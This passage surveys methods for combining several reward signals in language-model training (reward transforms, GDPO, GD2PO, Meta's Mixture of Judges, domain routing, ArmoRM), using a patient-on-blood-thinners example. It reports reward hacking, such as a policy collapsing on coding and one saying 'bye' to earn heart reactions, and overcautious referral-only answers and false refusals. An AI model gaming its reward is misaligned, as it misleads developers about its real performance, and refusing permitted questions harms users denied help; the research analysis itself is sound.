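In the paper's example, one response has a 0.9 probability of being good on each of two measures, while another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw Bradley–Terry scores have the same sum, so training favours neither. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and about 0.45, so with β = 1 the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

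In the example of the patient on blood thinners, suppose the invented scores are probabilities that an answer is good. The products are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for A, 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 for B and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for C, so B, the qualified answer, ranks first. Adding the corresponding raw scores instead would put B last, with 0.20 against 0.81 each for A and C.

The independence assumption is doubtful here, because an annotator who thinks A could cause a bleed may also find it less helpful. Without the assumption, A's probability of being good on both measures could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2, and B's anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5. B is a reasonable winner, but the two scores alone don't guarantee that it is more likely than A to be good on both.

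The sum has no explicit weights, and Wang and colleagues say that the reference values play that role. Moving the safety reference up or down changes which answer wins:

| Safety reference | A, direct | B, qualified | C, referral only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points lower | **0.584** | 0.484 | 0.197 |
| As above | 0.180 | **0.275** | 0.180 |
| One point higher | 0.076 | 0.148 | **0.154** |

A low safety reference is easy to beat, so safety soon stops mattering and training depends mainly on helpfulness. The researchers applied this idea in their experiment by raising the helpfulness reference from the median of the original model's responses to the 75th percentile, because an ordinary weighted sum had worked best with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness.

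They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on the HH-RLHF data and counted how often its responses beat the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. At every distance from the original model, the transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum. Part of the gain came from diminishing returns. With β = 1, improving a response from 0.99 to 0.999 on one measure makes it about ten times as likely under the raw score but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. Training therefore does less to encourage exploiting a reward model that already gives high scores. When they trained for harmlessness alone, the raw reward led to many answers telling the user to consult a doctor or another professional, much like C, and the transformed reward led to far fewer.

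### Thresholds from economics

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a similar idea from economics, where each extra unit of a good usually adds less satisfaction than the one before. In their main experiment, the transformation is

- ln(r − t + 1) if the score r is above a threshold t
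- b · (r − t) if it is at or below the threshold

The number b sets the penalty for falling below the threshold. A third setting controls how quickly the curve flattens above the threshold, and one value of this setting gives the logarithm.

If we apply the threshold t to the patient's safety scores with b = 2 and leave helpfulness unchanged, the choice of t alone determines which of the three answers wins. A wins at t = 0, B at t = 0.4 and C at t = 0.6. A high enough helpfulness score can still make up for a shortfall in safety, which a hard limit on harm would not allow.

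Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with the transformation on harmlessness only. They compared it with a plain sum, using a language model as judge:

| Settings | Wins on harmlessness, ties excluded | Wins on helpfulness, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| b = 2, with flattening | 75% | 52% |
| b = 1, with flattening | 88% | 7% |
| b = 2, no flattening | 65% | 60% |

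These settings act as weights, but they are hard to use that way. Lowering b from 2 to 1 made the model dodge questions, although one would expect a smaller penalty for harm to make it bolder. The researchers chose the settings in the first row because they gave the highest average of the two win rates in a search. Using that average is also a value judgement, since it treats a percentage point on harmlessness as equal to one on helpfulness.

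### Comparing responses within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), described earlier, gives each response an advantage, which is the number of standard deviations its reward lies above or below its group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With several rewards, the usual practice has been to add them and calculate the advantage from the total.

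*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows that this discards information. For example, two responses might be scored on two checks, each worth 0 or 1. If one response passes neither check and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response passes both checks, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages stay the same because the standard deviation doubles along with the gap. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that a response's advantage depends on its separate rewards only through their total.

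GDPO normalises each reward within the group first and then adds the results:

| Checks passed by the two responses | Totals | Advantages from the total | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; one | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| None; both | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| Only the first; only the second | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

A last step normalises the sums across the whole training batch, so that the signal does not grow as developers add rewards. Ichihara and colleagues had already proposed normalising each reward separately, without that last step. Separate normalisation also removes the hidden weight that a reward gains when its scores are more spread out, because multiplying all the safety scores by a hundred leaves their normalised values unchanged.

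Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, mathematics and programming. In the tool-calling test, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy when trained with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with the usual method, and used the correct format 80.7% of the time instead of 76.3%. Not dividing by the standard deviation would also distinguish totals of 1 and 2, but a model trained that way never learned the format.

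For mathematics, one reward was for correct answers and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B exceeded the limit in 91.5% of its answers to AIME competition problems and got 29.8% right. Training on the summed reward cut overruns to 10.8% but lowered accuracy to 23.1%. GDPO cut overruns to 6.5% and kept accuracy at 29.4%.

*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports a similar gain in image generation, with one reward for following the prompt and another for matching people's taste. Training on either reward alone lowered the other. Training on both with GDPO raised the prompt-following reward by 10.5% and the taste reward by 3.5%, while training on prompt-following alone raised that reward by only 6.8%. The two objectives compete in training, but a single image can do well on both, just as an answer can be both correct and short. In the painkiller question, no answer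 does well on both rewards, at least among A, B and C.

### When the signals cancel

Suppose the policy writes only A and C. On helpfulness, the advantages are 0.71 for A and −0.71 for C, and on safety the signs are reversed. Each response's two advantages add up to zero, so the policy learns nothing from this prompt. The batch step doesn't help, and neither does the adjustment to that step in *CorrGRPO* (2026), which multiplies all of a batch's advantages by the same factor.

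When three responses score 1, 1, 0 on one check and 0, 0, 1 on the other, GDPO computes non-zero advantages for each check, but the two sets are exact opposites and sum to zero. Liu, Dong and colleagues overlook this cancellation when they use the same scores as an example, and write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages.

With two responses in a group, normalisation also discards the size of the disagreement. Suppose A's safety score were 0.89 instead of 0.2, against C's 0.9. A would be far more helpful than C and almost as safe, and its unnormalised total would be higher (1.79 to 1.10). The normalised safety advantages would still be −0.71 for A and 0.71 for C, so a safety difference of 0.01 would cancel a helpfulness difference of 0.7. Safety therefore has the same influence on a prompt where little is at stake as on one where someone's life is at risk.

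In larger groups, the cancellation is usually partial. If the correlation between two rewards within a group is ρ, the standard deviation of their summed advantages is √(2 + 2ρ), which is 1.41 for unrelated rewards and zero for exact opposites. At the 26% agreement that Lee and colleagues measured on HH-RLHF, ρ would be about −0.68 if the scores followed a normal distribution, and the combined signal would be a little over half as strong as for unrelated rewards. Ichihara and colleagues tested two strongly opposed rewards, one favouring long answers and the other penalising them. With separate normalisation, Llama's scores barely changed. They consider this the right result when both rewards matter, but it leaves the developer with the original model's trade-off.

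Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, a June paper mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, try to stop conflicting responses from diluting the signal. After the separate normalisation, they remove a response by one of two rules:

- The sign filter removes it if one reward gives it a positive advantage and another a negative one. An advantage of exactly zero counts as neutral.
- The ratio filter divides the size of the weighted sum of its advantages by the sum of their sizes, and removes it if the result does not exceed a threshold. The ratio is 1 when all the advantages agree and 0 when they cancel completely.

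They then multiply each prompt's update by the share of responses that survived. If 4 of 16 responses survive, each of the four counts a quarter as much as it otherwise would. The prompt as a whole therefore has about a sixteenth of the influence of a prompt where all 16 survive with signals of similar size.

The filter doesn't help with a group of only A and C, because it removes both and the policy still learns nothing. Adding B makes the result worse. B's helpfulness is exactly average and its safety is slightly below average, so its advantages are 0 and −0.09. Both filters remove A and C as conflicted but keep B, so training makes B, the qualified answer, less likely. This result depends on B's neutral helpfulness score, but it shows that rewards can agree on a response and still move its probability in the wrong direction. GD2PO is more useful when the group also contains an answer that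 is above average on both measures, because the policy can then learn mainly from that answer.

The threshold of the ratio filter works like a weight. For two equally weighted rewards, a threshold of 0.8 keeps a conflicted response only if one advantage is more than nine times the size of the other, and a threshold of 0.5 requires more than three times. A response that is much more helpful than average and slightly less safe, with advantages of 1.5 and −0.3, passes at 0.5 but not at 0.8. The sign filter always removes such a response.

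Liu, Liu and colleagues tested their method on two pairs of rewards. For tool calls, the rewards were for correctness and for longer reasoning. For general questions, they used a usefulness model and a harmlessness model:

| Model and measure | GRPO on the sum | GDPO | GD2PO, sign filter | GD2PO, ratio filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, correct tool calls | 51.46% | 50.89% | 52.96% | 52.36% |
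| Qwen2.5 3B, correct tool calls | 61.24% | 61.57% | 62.88% | 62.35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correct tool calls | 57.05% | 55.44% | 58.79% | 58.79% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, average of useful and harmless | 5.756 | 5.760 | 5.808 | 5.779 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, average of useful and harmless | 5.425 | 5.600 | 5.703 | 5.667 |

The tool-calling gains over the better of the two older methods are one to two points, while five runs of the same method typically varied by one to six points. With a third reward, for format, the ratio filter did best, probably because more rewards produce more small disagreements, which the sign filter penalizes too heavily. The usefulness and harmlessness scores came from the same reward models used to train the policies, so they can't show whether people would prefer the answers.

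The researchers also tracked how many responses received advantages of opposite sign. For some models, the conflicts in tool calling faded early in training, while those between usefulness and harmlessness persisted. We would expect this if the tool-calling conflicts come mostly from skills the policy has yet to learn and the others come at least partly from values. When conflicts last, the filter keeps removing the same kind of response, so questions like the patient's influence the policy less and less relative to questions on which the rewards agree.

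### Correcting the direction of a step

Other methods keep the conflicting responses and change how they update the policy. The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space that increases the loss fastest, so training changes the parameters in the opposite direction.

Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives, the method that Chen and colleagues published in February 2026, corrects each step when the objectives' DPO losses conflict. With gradients gᵢ and user weights wᵢ that sum to one, a step goes as follows:

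1. Calculate the ordinary weighted gradient, g₀ = Σ wᵢgᵢ.
2. Find the mixture of gradients, with shares pᵢ that sum to one, that minimises G · g₀ + c‖g₀‖‖G‖, where G = Σ pᵢgᵢ. This puts more weight on objectives that g₀ would neglect or harm.
3. Cut each share pᵢ to its user weight wᵢ if it is larger, and recalculate G.
4. Step against g₀ + c‖g₀‖ · G/‖G‖.

The number c, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. To see what it does, take two gradients of length 1 whose dot product is −0.6, with user weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Per unit of step size, the losses change by about these amounts:

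| c | Loss with weight 0.8 | Loss with weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain weighted sum) | −0.68 | +0.28 |
| 0.4 | −0.51 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.34 | −0.28 |

At 0.8, the two objectives improve by nearly the same amount, although the user asked for a ratio of four to one. The cap in the third step is meant to prevent this drift, but it has no effect here because the correction is entirely on the second objective. The cap cuts that objective's share from 1 to 0.2, and the fourth step scales the result back to its original length. The cap does have an effect when the correction mixes both objectives. For example, it changes shares of 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.3 and 0.2, which reduces the second objective's part of the mixture from 70% to 40%.

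Chen and colleagues prove that any point where the method settles is also a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss, so in theory c affects the path training takes more than where it ends. However, fine-tuning usually stops long before the method settles, and a large network can have many stationary points. Chen and colleagues tried several values of c and used 0.4 for some models and 0.7 or 0.8 for others.

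The first test of the method used summaries of Reddit posts, with quality and brevity as objectives. The better summary was the longer one in 60% of about 93,000 pairs. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, Llama 3.1 8B improved on both objectives, while the two comparison methods improved only quality. On BeaverTails, with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, GPT-5.1 was instructed to put harmlessness first and preferred the method's answers in 53% to 77% of comparisons, across four models and two comparison methods. When the weights favoured harmlessness, however, the method's answers were slightly less harmless and much more helpful than those of the other methods. Many people would welcome that result, but the same weights produced a different trade-off in the other methods.

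Pareto-Lenient Consensus, which Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Compromise*, published in April, goes further and temporarily ignores an objective that is losing. Tan and colleagues argue that methods which protect every objective can get stuck at a poor compromise when the way to a better one leads through a temporary loss. For each token, they estimate an advantage Aₖ for each objective k and combine the advantages of all the others into a surplus:

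Sₖ = Σ wⱼAⱼ / ‖w₋ₖ‖, summed over every j except k

Here ‖w₋ₖ‖ is the length of the vector of the other objectives' weights. If Aₖ is negative and Sₖ is zero or positive, the method multiplies Aₖ by 2σ(−Sₖ/T). Otherwise it leaves Aₖ unchanged. The policy then trains on the weighted sum. When the other objectives gain a lot, the multiplier is close to zero, so the loss to objective k has little effect on the sum. The temperature T sets how quickly the multiplier falls as Sₖ grows.

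With only two objectives, the "consensus" is just the other objective. In the earlier group of A and C, with advantages of 0.71 and −0.71, equal weights and T = 0.05, A's gain in helpfulness almost erases its penalty for being unsafe, and C's gain in safety almost erases its penalty for being unhelpful. Both end up with an advantage of about 0.35. The advantages no longer cancel out, but training now encourages both the unsafe answer and the unhelpful one.

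On HH-RLHF prompts, with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 gave Llama 3.1 8B trained this way an average of 7.49, compared with 7.03 for a method that protects every objective. Both component scores were higher. A separate test with humour and helpfulness varied only the temperature:

| T | Humour | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.71 | 2.68 |
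| 0.05 | 1.69 | 0.83 | 2.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.51 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.92 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 1.50 | 1.77 |

The total changes little between T = 0.01 and T = 0.05, but the humour and helpfulness scores nearly swap. A developer who tuned T for the best total would pick 0.01 and get a more helpful, less funny model than at 0.05, without changing the weights. Tan and colleagues prove that the leniency fades as training settles, but the proof assumes that the advantage estimates become less noisy near the end. They acknowledge that the leniency could otherwise persist for a long time.

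### Stated weights and effective weights

These methods are good at finding improvements that a plain sum misses, and such improvements can resolve much of what looks like a conflict early in training. Once the policy reaches the Pareto front, no such improvements remain, and the choice among A, B and C depends on the weights and on settings that act like weights, such as the reference response, the filter threshold, c or T. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) similarly criticizes GDPO as still a form of implicit reward weighting. A conflict of values can therefore disappear from the training curves even though nobody has decided how to resolve it.

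Even the weights that developers state may have little effect. In the mathematics experiments, Liu, Dong and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5 to let a seven-billion-parameter model concentrate on correct answers. The share of AIME answers over the length limit moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, and it clearly increased only when the weight fell to 0.25. Staying short was so much easier than being right that the policy learned it first at almost any weight. Refusing is also easier than giving a careful answer about painkillers, so a modest weight on harmlessness might have a much larger effect than one would expect from its size.

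The remedy was to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one, so that a short answer earned the length reward only if it was correct. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on the length reward now steadily relaxed the length constraint, as expected.

The same method changes the result for the patient. If helpfulness counts only for answers with a safety score of at least 0.4, A loses its 0.9 for helpfulness and can no longer win. B, which could not win at any weight before, now wins when the safety weight is below about 0.47, and C wins above that. The developer still has to choose the threshold and the weight, but both are written down, so others can question them.

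## One reward model per task: domain routers and Meta's Mixture of Judges

The methods in the last section score every response with every reward model and then handle the disagreements. A developer can also avoid the disagreements by sorting prompts into domains and using one reward model for each domain. A response to a mathematics prompt then gets no safety score, and a response to a request for bomb-making instructions gets no helpfulness score. This is hard routing, like the safety tag in Llama 2, but with more categories.

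### Small reward models behind a router

Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism*, tested the idea on a small scale. They wanted to replace one large reward model with smaller ones, and to add new domains without retraining everything. Their five domains are five public datasets. They compared three designs, all built on DeBERTa, a family of small language models that read text but don't generate it:

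- MoRE has its router inside a single reward model. Near the output, a gate picks two of several expert layers and adds their outputs with weights, and a final layer turns the result into a score.
- RODOS has a separate reward model for each dataset, and an external router reads the prompt and picks one.
- ARLISS also picks one reward model per prompt, but it stores the router and the reward models as adapters, small sets of added weights that take turns on one shared base model.

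| Design | Parameters (millions) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, large | 435 | 69.72% |
| Single reward model, base size | 185 | 69.48% |
| MoRE, base size | 207 | 69.61% |
| RODOS, base size | 1,110 | 70.03% |
| ARLISS, base size | 197 | 69.75% |

These differences are too small to mean much. Namgoong and colleagues treat gaps below two percentage points as ties, and the whole table spans about half a point. Two of the datasets don't distinguish between the designs, because every design gets more than 99% right on one and about 50%, or chance, on the other. ARLISS matches the large model at less than half its size, but so does the base-size model without a router.

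The practical advantage of RODOS is that a developer can add a domain by training one new reward model and retraining the router, which took about a third of the total training time. ARLISS saves memory but is slower, taking 0.19 seconds per input compared with 0.08 for the large single model.

The choice of domains limits what the router can do about conflicting values. One of the five datasets, HH-RLHF, counts as a single domain, so one reward model has to learn both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the router cannot influence how that model balances them.

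### How the Mixture of Judges works

Meta applied the same idea to training a large policy. In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) call their method Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO) and its set of checks a Mixture of Judges. They object to using one weighted sum of rewards for all prompts, because a mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may work well for safe questions but lead to risky answers to dangerous ones.

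Meta's Mixture of Judges method divides prompts into tasks that don't overlap, either during data collection or by having a language model classify each prompt. Each task has its own reward model, judges and optimiser settings. In mathematics and coding, for example, the policy generates more responses per prompt and may move further from the original model than in general chat, because the judges for those tasks are precise.

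A judge returns only pass or fail. Some judges are programs that compare a final answer with the stored solution, run code through tests or check whether a response follows an instruction such as "use no commas". Others are language models that look for refusals, factual errors or unsafe content. Judges are meant to catch mistakes that reward models miss. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model gives 4.75 to a solution that ends in the wrong answer, 15, and 4.59 to one that ends in the correct answer, −15. A judge with the stored solution can correct this error.

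With the optimiser that Xu and colleagues call CRPG, a training step for one task goes as follows:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. The task's judges check every response, and a single failure marks it as violating.
3. The reward model's score becomes the probability of beating a baseline answer to the same prompt, as in the log-sigmoid sum but without the logarithm.
4. A violating response gets zero instead. For the others, the reward shrinks as the policy moves away from the original model.
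5. The optimiser subtracts the average reward, then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

A violation therefore reduces a response's reward to zero, but no lower. Within a task, this applies whether the violation is serious or trivial.

Xu and colleagues also tested two other optimisers, CODPO and CRRAFT. CODPO builds a DPO pair from the highest-scoring response that passed and the lowest-scoring one that failed. CRRAFT discards the violating responses and trains the policy to imitate the best of the rest. None of the three optimisers needs a multiplier like the one in Safe RLHF.

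Each task l produces its own gradient, gₗ, and the method adds them up to change the policy's parameters θ:

θ ← θ + α · Σ ρₗgₗ

Here α is the step size and ρₗ is a weight the developer sets in advance for each task. The weighted sum is now over gradients instead of rewards. Xu and colleagues don't give the values of ρₗ they used.

### Five tasks on a 70-billion-parameter model

The experiment used Llama 3 70B and five tasks. A helpfulness reward model covered general chat, instruction following, and mathematics and coding. An engagement reward model predicted whether users would like a response, and a safety reward model scored responses to prompts with harmful intent. After supervised training and a short round of DPO, the researchers ran 600 steps with each optimiser.

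They compared the results with two standard methods. One was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, run without judges and with a single reward model trained on all the preference data. The other was a longer run of DPO.

| Measure | DPO | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat), win rate | 16.3% | 24.8% | 25.9% | 43.2% | 18.1% |
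| Arena-Hard (difficult requests), win rate | 18.3% | 24.3% | 31.2% | 36.8% | 16.8% |
| IFEval (instructions) | 79% | 81% | 83% | 83% | 70% |
| MATH | 45% | 46% | 48% | 47% | 46% |
| HumanEval (coding), no examples | 59% | 0.6% | 76% | 70% | 57% |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70% | 66% | 71% | 68% | 67% |
| Predicted engagement | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Safety violations | 2% | 3% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
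| False refusals | 17% | 12% | 4% | 12% | 24% |

PPO scored only 0.6% on coding without examples in the prompt, although the policy could still solve 66% of the problems when given four examples. Xu and colleagues attribute the low score to reward hacking, in which a policy learns to get high rewards without doing the task well. When they removed the judges from CRPG, its coding scores without examples also fell sharply after about 180 steps. This indicates that the judges matter, but no experiment keeps them and drops the sorting, so the sorting's contribution is unknown.

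The last two rows of the table are more relevant to the conflict between values. CRPG, CRRAFT and CODPO used the same prompts, reward models and judges, but CRPG had the most safety violations and the fewest false refusals, and CODPO had the reverse. A developer who chose CRPG for its mathematics and coding scores would also have chosen its balance between safety and helpfulness, perhaps without noticing.

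Xu and colleagues say that CRPG and CRRAFT consistently beat PPO and DPO on all benchmarks, but CRPG's safety violations and CRRAFT's engagement score are exceptions. The false refusal figures may also look better than they should, because the test draws on ideas from XSTest, which Meta included in the training prompts for general chat. XSTest is a public set of unsafe prompts and harmless ones that look dangerous.

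### The patient's question as chat or as safety

The question from the patient on blood thinners belongs to two domains, because it is an ordinary request for information and a bad answer could cause serious harm. But the tasks can't overlap, so the question has to go into just one.

Meta's definitions point towards general chat, which covers prompts without unsafe intent, mostly casual conversation and requests for information. The patient has no harmful intent. In general chat, the helpfulness model scores the three answers, so A, the direct one, gets 0.9, B, the qualified one, gets 0.55, and C, the bare referral, gets 0.2. (The invented scores stand in here for the probability of beating the baseline.)

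The false refusal judge may then lower C's reward to zero. This judge checks only the response for signs of a refusal. It doesn't need the prompt because the sorting has already determined that the prompt deserves an answer. If it counts C as a refusal, and the batch contains only these three responses, the rewards after subtracting the average are +0.42 for A, +0.07 for B and −0.48 for C, so training strongly encourages the risky answer.

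General chat has a factuality judge, but Meta applied it only to trivia and school science questions with stored answers. If A were wrong about the drug, no judge would catch the mistake.

Now suppose the classifier labels the same question "harmful intent". The safety model scores C at 0.9, B at 0.5 and A at 0.2, and if the safety judge flags A, A's reward drops to zero. Subtracting the average then leaves +0.43 for C, +0.03 for B and −0.47 for A, so training now encourages C, the answer that gives almost no help.

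| Category | A, direct | B, qualified | C, referral only |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat, C flagged as a refusal | **+0.42** | +0.07 | −0.48 |
| Harmful intent, A flagged as unsafe | −0.47 | +0.03 | **+0.43** |

Like Llama 2's tag, the category determines which reward model takes precedence before any of them runs. But Llama 2's safety model also scored untagged prompts. Here, the safety model doesn't score general chat at all, so the training records can't show whether it would have disagreed with the model that did.

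Judges could also select B. If one task used both the safety judge and the false refusal judge, and they flagged A and C, only B would still get a reward. A developer could use both judges in a category for medical questions, and whether that category exists matters more to this patient than the accuracy of any reward model.

### When the sorting is wrong

Neither Namgoong and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report how often their prompts end up in the wrong domain. Both assign domains largely by the dataset a prompt came from. Under this method, a prompt from a safety dataset is a safety prompt by definition, so the label can't be wrong, though it can be unsuitable for the prompt.

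The closest measurement comes from Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*. Their system uses a language model to choose a reward function for each query, and to find or write a new one if nothing suitable exists. They tested the choice on 400 items from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, with a pool of 50 reward models:

| Method | Items passed |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 78.4% |
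| Best single reward model | 87.2% |
| Choice by GPT-5.1 | 90.4% |
| Best possible choice | 93.5% |

Choosing at random thus scored 12 points lower than choosing well. In a separate training experiment, random choice also made the policy worse on almost all tests. These results show that the choice matters, but they don't show how much harm a real classifier's errors would do, because it would make far fewer of them than random choice. They also cover only items where the benchmark has a preferred response. For the patient's question, an error rate would not mean much because both labels are defensible.

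Small changes in wording can also change how a model treats a request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) found that models still changed their behaviour under minor paraphrases. Both results concern trained policies, but a router that reads only the prompt has the same limited evidence about what the user wants.

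Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI responded by scoring the answer instead of judging the user's intent. For GPT-5, they multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. The log-sigmoid sum ranks answers by the same product, so B wins again. However, their helpfulness score also rewards indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal and useful alternatives. If that raised C's helpfulness from 0.2 to above 0.31, C would win.

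In a controlled comparison with refusal training, the new method made answers safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on malicious ones. The method still requires some sorting, because Yuan and colleagues apply the reward to safety-related prompts and assume that each has a safety category with its own written policy. But the category now determines which policy applies, and the reward still counts both helpfulness and safety.

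### What separate tasks leave unresolved

Treating tasks separately makes sense when their domains don't overlap. A safety score, for example, adds little but noise to a geometry problem. Xu and colleagues argue that a large enough model could learn to do its best on both safe and unsafe prompts, whereas a combined reward would make it compromise on both. The rules are also fairly easy to read, so an outsider can see from the paper which judges check which tasks and can object that general chat should have a safety judge.

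The claim that tasks no longer have to compromise is weaker, because all the tasks change the same parameters. A later Meta paper, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025), shows the effect. It used a variant of the Mixture of Judges to train Llama 3 70B on three tasks: helpfulness, safety and "Love". The Love reward model predicted whether users of Meta's chatbot would react to a response with a heart. Each reward model had its own prompts.

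Han and colleagues kept the weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety and varied the weight for Love. They then tested the policies on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version:

| Weight for Love | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

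Helpfulness fell although the Love model never scored a helpfulness prompt. Safety scores also fell in both versions. Raising one weight reduces the relative influence of the others, so when Love's weight is 0.3, safety's share of the total drops from 30% to 23% even though its own weight hasn't changed. The "bye" responses are reward hacking, since people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

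The Love model also tended to penalise proper refusals, because users rarely love them. Han and colleagues left most of this bias in place and relied on the safety reward to counter it. But the safety reward applied only to adversarial prompts, while the Love reward applied to ordinary ones. Safety training could therefore help on an ordinary prompt that called for a refusal only if its effects carried over from adversarial prompts.

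The choice of tasks reflects a developer's priorities. In its 2024 list, Meta gave engagement its own task and reward model, while factual accuracy got only a judge that covers part of general chat. Another developer might have done the opposite. People can question these choices because Meta published the list, but they can't judge the balance between the tasks without knowing how Meta weighted them.

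### From reward models to specialist teachers

Large developers have since added more categories. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a general reinforcement learning stage with more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) describes 16 sub-topics and over 30 scoring services.

Many developers now also sort prompts at a later stage, in a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. They first train a specialist for each domain with reinforcement learning, then combine the specialists in one policy. The policy writes a response, and the specialist for the prompt's domain acts as its teacher, giving feedback on every token. According to *MOPD-Router* (2026), the developers of GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 all use this method, and each prompt usually gets one teacher, chosen by its domain label. The model in the *Solar Open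 2 Technical Report* (2026) had twelve teachers and used exactly one for each prompt. For the much smaller model in the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), each prompt's label comes from its source dataset, as in the work by Namgoong and colleagues.

The label determines which teacher gives feedback, but not how strongly that feedback counts. The hidden weight that the last section described between rewards therefore also exists between domains. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) measures how widely the feedback varies within each domain and rescales it towards a common level.

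Conflicts between domains also persist after sorting. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists how to handle them as a separate decision for developers. In *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared policies trained on two domains with policies trained on one. Mathematics and coding worked well together. When the researchers paired medicine with either, many layers of the network received conflicting updates, and medical accuracy was lower than when training on medicine alone.

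Their remedy has a teacher from another domain also assess the response, which sorting had prevented. The method strengthens the feedback on tokens where the two teachers agree and weakens it where they disagree. It also removes part of any update that conflicts with the second teacher's feedback. In the pairings that included medicine, this raised medical accuracy by 5.6 to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary routing.

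*MOPD-Router* drops the domain labels, because one prompt can combine conversation, mathematics and code, and ordinary chat data often have no reliable labels. For each token, it compares each teacher's proposed correction with what that teacher learned in its specialist training. It gives weight only to teachers whose corrections point in the same direction as their training. On labelled data, this scored 3.95 points higher on average than routing by domain label.

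The teachers in that experiment specialised in mathematics, coding and instruction following, while Tian and colleagues used teachers for mathematics, coding and medicine. Most of these tests have right and wrong answers, so a better score is a good reason to prefer a routing method. Neither experiment included a safety teacher. If one were added, a token-by-token router could give more weight to the helpfulness teacher in one half of a sentence about painkillers and to the safety teacher in the other, and the developer would no longer even have a category label to inspect.

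## ArmoRM: a learned gate over nineteen named objectives

Sorting by domain gives each prompt a label, which people can read and dispute. A gate replaces the label with a set of learned weights, one per expert. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, a much-studied example. ArmoRM scores a response on 19 named objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and safety, and a small network uses the prompt to set the weight of each objective. The researchers wanted a reward model that people could inspect. If 60% of a high score came from length and 40% from helpfulness, a developer could see this and correct it.

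### Nineteen scores from one model

The first stage uses eight datasets in which people or language models rated single responses on a scale. Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept these ratings because turning them into preference pairs would discard how much better one response was than another.

| Dataset | Examples | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
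| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Safe or unsafe |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | General score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | Judge model's score |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | Adds to UltraFeedback's instruction following |

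They rescaled every rating to lie between 0 and 1, with "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0. Then they took an existing Bradley–Terry reward model built on Llama 3 8B, removed its final layer and added a new one with 19 outputs. If f(x, y) is the model's internal state at the end of the response, r the ratings and W the new layer, training minimises the squared error:

E‖Wᵀf(x, y) − r‖²

Each example has ratings from only one dataset, so its loss includes only the objectives rated in that dataset. Training changed only W, so the 19 experts are different weighted sums of the same 4,096 numbers. Those numbers come from a model already trained to predict overall preference.

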